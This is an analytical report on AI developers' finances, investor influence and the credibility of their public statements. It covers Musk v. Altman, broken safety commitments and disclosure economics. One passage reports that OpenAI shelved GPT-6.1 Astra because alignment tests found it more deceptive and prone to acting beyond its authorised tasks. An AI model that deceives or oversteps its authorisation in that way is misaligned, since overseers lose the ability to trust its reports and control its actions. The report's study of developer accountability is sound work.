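Anthropic's final prospectus gives Amazon's and Google's stakes, and *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) explains how Amazon could increase its share by converting old loans into stock. The sovereign wealth funds' stakes are harder to find. Institutional Investor reports that Singapore's fund GIC co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 and that MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, took part. Fortune (2026) also lists a Qatari fund among Anthropic's backers.

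| Developer | Investor | Known stake or investment | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | Access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Up to $50 billion, promised in February 2026 | $35 billion depends on conditions; exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI's Frontier platform |
| OpenAI | SoftBank and Nvidia | $30 billion each, promised in February 2026 | No full list is public |
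| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%, or about 24% if it converts all its loans | No general vote; may recover loans by withholding payments it owes Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | No general vote; can defer some promised funding |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | $10 billion of stock bought in November 2026 | No general vote on those shares |
| Anthropic | GIC, MGX and a Qatari fund | Individual stakes not public | Not public |
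| SpaceXAI | Nvidia, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | Part of a $20 billion round in January 2026 | Stakes became SpaceX stock; no special rights are public |
| SpaceXAI | Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | $3 billion | Stake became SpaceX stock; no special rights are public |

MGX has also invested in OpenAI, so it has money in all three rivals. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. A small investor can have a contractual right to confidential information about a company's finances and plans. Outsiders do not know whether MGX has that right at any of the three.

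The limits on Anthropic's largest investors are weaker than they look. Its agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon now owns more than 12%, so the cap evidently did not stop it from acquiring more. Amazon's non-voting shares also usually become ordinary voting shares if it sells them to an unrelated buyer.

### Broadcom as supplier, lender and shareholder

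Broadcom, an American chip company, supplies and leases equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it money for the rent, guarantees some of its other financing and owns some of its stock. Broadcom works with Google on TPUs, the AI chips Google designed as an alternative to Nvidia's. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report by Wang and colleagues published by KSL, describes Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years. Broadcom's loan could cover about a third of this.

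Anthropic never receives the loan in cash. When a quarterly rent payment falls due, it can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. Rijo found that these notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion rent payment that Anthropic deferred for five years at 9% would therefore grow to

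$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion.

At 13%, it would grow to about $1.90 billion. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could increase its stake in Anthropic by lending it the money to rent Broadcom's equipment.

This arrangement helps Anthropic get chips before it has earned the money to pay for them, but it could lose that help when it most needs it. Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and limit its use of the loan. It also disclosed "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's roles. In April, Broadcom had told its own investors that Anthropic's access to new chips depended on its continued commercial success, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*.

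Broadcom bought about $1 billion of non-voting stock in Anthropic in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation in the sale at about $1.5 trillion, so Broadcom's purchase was less than a tenth of 1% of the company. The shareholder list alone would understate how much the two companies depend on each other. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, and Campbell and Pau, two reporters at The Information, call Broadcom's guarantee of an earlier $35 billion chip order a risky way to increase demand for its chips.

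### Following money through a special-purpose vehicle

That earlier order went through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to pool investors' money into one holding or transaction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the vehicle, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment.

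The lenders fall into three groups:

| Group | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Paid before B, with support from Broadcom |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Paid before B, with support from Broadcom |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Paid last, with no support from Broadcom |

Broadcom's support is reportedly limited to $29 billion. Group B earns more because it bears more risk if Anthropic fails.

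Epoch AI could name the vehicle, its guarantor and its leading lenders, which are Blackstone, several banks and funds managed by the investment firm Apollo. But Apollo invests mostly on behalf of other people, such as insurance customers and pension savers, and the public cannot see whose money its funds put into this deal. Another vehicle, for $63 billion, is harder to trace because Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) names the main lenders but not the vehicle or its owners.

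Vehicles that hold shares can be even more opaque. One of the best-documented sales of Anthropic stock became public because the seller, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had gone bankrupt. Its administrators needed court approval to sell the stake in 2024, and in their filings they named the largest buyer as ATIC Third International Investment Company, which was paying about $500 million. ATIC belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, which few readers would have guessed from the name.

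Courts do not normally force the disclosure of who finances a developer. Suppose 20 investors buy Anthropic shares through a company in Delaware. Anthropic's shareholder register would list the company, and the company's manager would know the 20 names. If the manager reported the fundraising to the SEC, the public form would give the amount raised and the number of investors, but not their names. One of the 20 could be another company with its own undisclosed investors.

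Even large business relationships can be hard to find in public filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings from the same year and found 18 financial or supply relationships. Both sides named each other in only four. Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai, an internet company to which it had committed about $11.6 billion, and Alphabet described its large investment in Anthropic only as one in "a private company". These omissions may be legal, because companies have to disclose what is important to their own investors, which may not include everything that matters to the public.

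### Do ownership registers help?

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a holding, whatever name is on the register. The Corporate Transparency Act, which the United States passed in 2021, required many small companies to identify anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. The Treasury kept this information in a database open to officials but not the public. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies created in the United States, which would include the Delaware company in the example above. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, but they can leave out American owners.

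Britain's register of company owners is public and free to search. Since 2016, most UK companies have had to name anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, the power to appoint most of the directors, or other significant influence. At first, the government checked very little of what companies submitted. In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Britain began to require identity checks for directors and owners in November 2025. These should catch invented people but may miss a real person standing in for someone else.

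A separate UK register covers foreign companies that own British property. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Advani and colleagues found that information about the owners was missing or not public for about 70% of the properties they examined, partly because of exemptions for trusts. Registers can still deter secrecy. After Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm popular with money launderers, had to disclose their controllers in 2017, the number of new ones fell sharply, though some of their users may have moved elsewhere.

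European Union countries had to open their registers of company owners to the public until November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted access violated the owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Several countries closed their registers soon afterwards. Under a 2024 directive, people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, can get access. It is less clear whether someone studying investors' influence on AI companies would qualify.

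These laws would miss most AI investors even if everyone obeyed them. Five people who each owned 20% of an investment vehicle would all be below the 25% threshold. The SEC sets a lower threshold for listed companies, requiring anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock to identify themselves. But this rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, which make up most of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the prospectus's sections on major holders and related parties also rely on voting stock, so they leave out some of Anthropic's most important financial relationships.

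### Political spending and the funding of critics

Developers and their investors also spend money to influence the politicians who regulate AI. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Brockman and his wife separately gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Donald Trump. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta has financed its own political groups, and Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election.

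Voters can trace some of this money. Super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but many campaigning nonprofits do not have to name theirs publicly. If a company gives to a super PAC through one of these nonprofits, the public record may show only the nonprofit. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so Anthropic deserves credit for announcing its donation. Brockman's gifts are easy to find because he made them in his own name, but this makes it harder to tell whether he was acting for himself or advancing OpenAI's interests.

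OpenAI has demanded to know who funds its critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked for information about all its funders.

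Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind the opposition to its reorganisation. The question was reasonable because Musk owned a competitor and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the plan. Both Encode and the Midas Project said he did not fund them. But OpenAI did not need a critic's messages about a state bill to find out who funded the critic. Small groups also must pay lawyers to answer such demands, which could discourage them from criticising a wealthy company.

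The public has an interest in knowing who funds these groups. American charities publish their tax returns but can usually remove donors' names. Private foundations must list their grants, so a reader can sometimes identify a charity's funders from those lists. Some funders have interests of their own. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have both given heavily to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. Groups funded by either man should say so when they compare Anthropic with its rivals.

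### What a useful disclosure would list

Anthropic has already published much of what outsiders would need, but they have to assemble it from a long prospectus, 33 attached documents and other companies' filings. Each developer could instead publish one table and update it after every funding round or major contract. A threshold of 1% would be low enough to reveal important investors without naming every small one; at Anthropic's valuation in its share sale, 1% was worth about $15 billion. Developers could keep the prices they pay for chips secret, but they should publish any revenue targets that investors have attached to funding, because these show how strongly the investors reward rapid growth. The table would list:

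- every investor with at least 1% of the company, with or without votes, and the person or government behind it;
- any right to choose directors, attend board meetings, block decisions, see confidential information or use the developer's technology;
- money that investors have promised but not yet paid, and what the developer must do to get it;
- loans, guarantees and minimum purchases, including who can cancel them and what happens after a default;
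- every special-purpose vehicle that holds the developer's shares or finances its computers, with its manager, guarantors and largest investors;
- political donations by the company and its senior executives, including donations to nonprofits, and grants to groups that study or campaign on AI.

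## Have public statements matched private plans and later conduct?

To find out whether a developer's leaders mean what they say about their plans, outsiders have to compare public statements with private records from the same period and with what the company later did. A complete list of investors and contracts would reveal the pressures on the developer, but not whether its leaders were sincere. When statements don't match the records or later conduct, someone may have lied, or they may have meant what they said and later changed their mind. The company may also have broken a promise it always intended to keep, for example by missing a date for publishing a report. Anyone can spot a broken promise if the promise was clear enough, but it usually takes private records to tell a lie from a change of mind.

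The largest collection of such records came out in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Jurors saw hundreds of private messages, journal entries and company documents, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*.

### OpenAI's for-profit plans in 2017

When OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit in December 2015, they said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts. Musk left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, which is a legal duty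 to use donations for the purpose the donor intended.

The records show that Musk took part in the early for-profit planning. His court filing quoted him as insisting on a September 2017 call that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer notes of the same call, in which Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary American corporation, and the founders used "B-corp" for a company with a public purpose. Musk wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), he testified at the trial that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to how it came to overshadow the nonprofit.

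The talks failed over who would be in charge. Local News Matters describes a proposal that would have given Musk a bare majority of the equity and 11% each to Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI says Musk demanded full control and the others refused. Musk then told them in an email quoted by Fortune (2025) that he had "had enough", and warned that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", according to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* (2026). Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman also wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure.

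In his private journal for 6 November 2017, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

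OpenAI's explanation is that Brockman was deciding whether to accept an offer. In October, Musk had asked him and Sutskever, through Zilis, to commit to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for some time. According to OpenAI, they refused because they didn't want to make a promise they might break, and they had already told Musk and his staff that they preferred a for-profit. They were also trying to avoid a merger with Musk's car company, Tesla. Altman testified that Musk had proposed the merger repeatedly (Fortune, 2026). *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

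This accounts well for the sentence about lying, since Brockman was writing about a promise he had decided not to make. It accounts less well for his view that Musk would be right to call them dishonest. Other parts of the entry favor OpenAI. Brockman ranked a well-funded nonprofit second among his options, after a B-corp with suitable controls and ahead of quitting. According to the notes, Altman cared most about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated and was willing to work out a B-corp if the nonprofit made them unhappy. So the September assurances may have been sincere. The journal is good evidence that by November both men were hiding how much they wanted a for-profit without Musk, though it doesn't prove that either lied to him.

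Brockman also had a financial motive. In August 2017 he asked himself in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion. Wanting to get rich does not show that he deceived anyone, but OpenAI publicly justified its restructuring by the cost of building advanced AI and did not mention his financial motive.

Musk may have been uninformed only briefly. OpenAI says that in January 2018 he agreed to a plan that involved a for-profit subsidiary and aimed to raise $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency, but turned against it later that month. In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said only that it expected to need substantial resources. The public did not learn of the for-profit arm until OpenAI announced it in March 2019, about 18 months after the call in which Musk and the other founders had discussed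 setting one up.

### A verdict about time limits

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026. She considered Zilis's September email alongside Brockman's November journal entry and refused to dismiss Musk's fraud accusation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). But the claims against OpenAI that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jurors did not have to decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

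The jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI did not decide whether it had breached a trust. That claim has a three-year time limit, and Musk filed his federal case on 5 August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit had existed since 2019. Musk said the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, OpenAI removed its cap on profits. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree with OpenAI that Musk had sued too late, and answered only the first question on the verdict form.

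The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the dispute was about facts. The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk nevertheless announced he would appeal. The verdict does not support what either side's lead lawyer said about the evidence. William Savitt, for OpenAI, told reporters that the facts showed OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit, and Steven Molo, for Musk, said the evidence of a breach was strong.

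Even a ruling on the trust might not have settled whether OpenAI's leaders had been honest. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk gave his money without conditions. If they were right, there was no trust to breach, even if the founders had been misleading. A court could also have found that OpenAI's leaders breached a trust while sincerely believing that they were serving the mission. The documents and sworn testimony are therefore more useful than the verdict for judging whether to believe OpenAI.

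### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

The trial also produced new evidence about Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023. OpenAI said that day that the board had concluded he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. The directors gave the public no examples.

After Altman's return, a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. Its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. The lawyers found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of worries about unsafe products, the speed of OpenAI's work,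 its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. They also found that the old board had acted within its powers but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

This cleared Altman of less than it seemed to. Conduct that does not oblige a board to dismiss someone may still give it good reason to do so. WilmerHale accepted that the board had described its reasons accurately, which means the directors believed Altman had not been candid. The summary doesn't state whether they were right. It rules out problems with what OpenAI told investors and customers, but not with what Altman told the board, which was the subject of the accusation. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. OpenAI did not publish a full report, the underlying documents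 or any examples of the disputed conduct.

In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, discussed a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in the same case that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Jurors also watched recorded testimony from a former director who had worried that Altman's behaviour fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026).

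The ChatGPT example is better evidence of poor oversight than of dishonesty. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become as popular as it did, so management may not have thought the launch worth mentioning to the board. But directors cannot supervise a company if they learn about its products only when the public does.

Other witnesses blamed the directors for following bad legal advice. Experts who spoke to Atkins for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The board withheld its examples in November 2023, so employees had to choose between a vague accusation and a chief executive they knew, and most sided with Altman.

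The sworn accounts of former directors make it likely that Altman kept the board poorly informed. It is much less clear how often, if ever, he lied to the board, because much of the detailed evidence that he did is second-hand or unpublished.

### Promises that anyone can check

No other developer has had so much of its private correspondence exposed, but several have made public promises that outsiders can check without a court order.

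In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, on superalignment, its term for learning to control AI systems much more capable than people. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported that the superalignment team had never received it. According to Quartz, the team's sources said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

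That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as the promise it had made in July 2023. It was a different promise, because "safety efforts" can include routine work on products already on sale, such as blocking harmful requests. The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing capacity OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its capacity every year, it would have 1,600 units after four years, and the promised 20 units would be 1.25% of the total.

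OpenAI could not deliver the promised computing power once the team no longer existed, though it could argue that it had until 2027 to do so. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is therefore strong, although it comes mostly from unnamed sources. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team had used. No public evidence shows whether its leaders meant to keep the promise when they made it.

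Anthropic's best-known commitment was to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the safeguards required by its own policy in place in time. It made this commitment in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework (a developer's published rules for judging dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require). Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before it released the first model to need a stricter set of safeguards, it narrowed its security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop certain employees from stealing the model. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors pressed ahead.

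Anthropic published these revisions, and nothing suggests that its founders were insincere in 2023, so the company seems to have changed its mind. Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a careful developer that stops competing loses its influence over the others. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause, and Anthropic could easily have foreseen in 2023 that they wouldn't. Its record on small lapses is better. In October 2024 it disclosed, without outside pressure, that it had finished one set of required tests three days late.

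In 2023, Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish reports on their significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card about two months before general availability, earlier than it had said it would. The explanation was still weak, because Google had already opened the "experimental" model to the public, and TechCrunch found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was generally available, had no card either. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, which the company denied. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when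 it launched the model that November.

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, missed a deadline it had set for itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI released a draft in time, but the draft covered only models it had not yet begun to develop. The company said it would publish a revised version by 10 May. That date passed without public explanation, and xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. In the meantime, it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, had also signed up in Seoul and missed the February deadline. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a similar delay there could break the law.

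Meta changed its position on whether outsiders could download its models. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published a long argument for releasing models openly. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released that way, and in April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, that people could use but not download. Zuckerberg had said in interviews in 2024 that he might keep a model closed if its abilities made an open release irresponsible. He had never promised unconditionally to release models openly, but developers who built products on Meta's open models had good reason to expect more open releases.

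### Plans and setbacks that developers chose to disclose

Developers have also disclosed information voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, has reported on the two dated goals Altman set for automating research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had met the first, a research intern, and was still aiming for the second, a fully automated researcher, by March 2028. Two months later, it published supporting figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users.

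It is debatable whether an intern who finished fewer than half of such tasks would be a success. But OpenAI published the weak results along with the strong ones, so readers can disagree with its verdict. Its conduct has also matched its stated plan so far, though some people find the plan alarming.

OpenAI gave up more when it admitted a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Zico Kolter did not name the models when he testified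 that his committee had asked for two delays, but here the public knows the model, the reason and the official who gave it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders would need results from the same tests on both models to judge how far OpenAI had fixed the problem.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This gives outsiders a rough measure of how close Anthropic is to "closing the loop". But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a high figure helps advertise Claude, which Anthropic sells to other businesses. Anthropic was also selective about what it disclosed. It later cut most of the key evidence from METR's public report on the same subject.

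On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He announced it while it was still under way, so people could comment before the training began. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will still slow down voluntarily, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. The effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during it. Nobody outside the company can see when a training run starts, so the public cannot verify the dates Amodei gave.

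### How far the evidence supports a general judgement

OpenAI's record looks worst partly because people have examined it most closely. A rich competitor with a personal grievance spent two years obtaining the company's documents, and its board publicly accused its chief executive of a lack of candour. Watchdog groups then compiled legal papers, press reports and insiders' accounts into the OpenAI Files, described in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). The public has seen much less private correspondence from the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers.

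Differences in scrutiny could make one company look more deceptive than another that is equally dishonest. Suppose two companies each deceive the public ten times. If outsiders have a 60% chance of discovering each deception at one company and a 10% chance at the other, they will find about six at the first and one at the second. Agreements that stop former employees from criticising a company can further lower the chance of discovery.

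Evidence of candour is uneven too, because companies choose which plans and setbacks to announce. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about automating their own research than most of their rivals, but that may be partly because they have more to report.

Public commitments allow a fairer comparison between developers, since anyone can check them without leaks or lawsuits. OpenAI doesn't stand out on these. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Google published late and xAI missed its own deadline. We can't tell from these cases how often developers keep their word, because journalists and watchdogs write far more about failures than about promises kept. But the cases do show that a developer's promise is weak evidence of what it will do once keeping it becomes expensive or inconvenient.

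There is much less evidence of outright lying. The most serious accusations concern OpenAI, and even there the documents show concealment more clearly than lying. The lack of similar accusations against other developers is only slightly reassuring, because no court has examined their founders' journals.

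## When is a developer's statement about itself believable?

Lawsuits and leaks expose only a small part of what AI developers keep private. Otherwise, outsiders have to judge a developer's statement by what the developer would gain from misleading them and how easily they could detect the deception. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly as it applies to job applicants, salesmen and company managers.

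### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that is free to make, doesn't bind the speaker and can't be checked by listeners. Much of what developers write about their values is cheap talk, but it can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that must give a new worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

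In most cases, a developer's interests partly match its listener's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker in this position can communicate, but only vaguely. Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. A regulator wants to estimate the number correctly. The developer wants the estimate to exceed the truth by a fixed amount, *b*, and its dissatisfaction grows with the square of the estimate's distance from that target.

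If the regulator believed exact numbers, the developer would always exaggerate. But it may tell the truth if it can only choose between two vague messages. With *b* = 0.1, the messages "below 0.3" and "above 0.3" are both credible. The regulator would estimate 0.15 after the first and 0.65 after the second. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so it has no preference between the messages. With a less safe model, it would rather say "below 0.3" than have the regulator estimate 0.65.

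In general, the boundary between two credible messages is ½ − 2*b*, which follows from an equation in Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*. The same equation gives the most detailed messages the regulator can believe:

| Developer's bias (*b*) | Credible messages |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | None |

Outsiders learn more from a developer's admission that a model has serious problems than from its assurance that a model is safe, because the message most favourable to the developer is always the vaguest.

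Comparisons can be credible even when the speaker has a strong bias. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants the customer to buy one but doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and an honest ranking raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. OpenAI reported that its agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. By the same logic, that report is more believable as a ranking than as a measure of how good the agents are at either task. This reasoning applies only if the developer doesn't care which item comes first. A developer that feared new rules on cyberattacks might have a reason to rank some other danger higher.

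A listener can also learn more by asking two informed people separately. Wolitzky shows that if the listener can respond to any disagreement in a way that both people dislike, each will tell the truth as long as the other does.

### Why silence looks bad

A developer that can prove its claims has a different problem, because people can draw conclusions from what it leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may label it vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer assumes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

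Suppose developers' test results are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If nobody published, outsiders would assume each developer had the average result, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. The silent ones would now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and the average among those still silent would fall to 0.125. This continues until even developers with poor results publish, to avoid looking worse than they are. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't falsify them.

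Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Grossman's sceptical buyer would have assumed, correctly, that the true estimate was close to two, because a higher figure is worse news to someone worried about rapid progress.

But Milgrom's result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on an average model, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishes the best five. Those five would average about 0.86, and the other 15 about 0.38. A reader who saw only the five would probably think the model was excellent. Knowing that there were 20 tests would at least let the reader infer that none of the missing scores was higher than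 the lowest published one.

Developers also stay silent when publishing would hurt them, for example by helping competitors or hackers. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that such a firm publishes only if its result is good enough to make up for the loss. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the loss is *c*, firms hide everything below 2*c*. They would hide the worst fifth of results if the loss were 0.1, and all of them if it were 0.5. This gives developers a reason to exaggerate the loss. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping its competitors, outsiders could not judge how much the evidence would have helped those competitors.

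### When outsiders don't know whether there is anything to report

Silence is also safer when a firm might have nothing to report. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold even information that competitors couldn't use. In his best-known explanation, investors can't tell whether a manager knows anything, and a manager who knows nothing can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from managers with no news.

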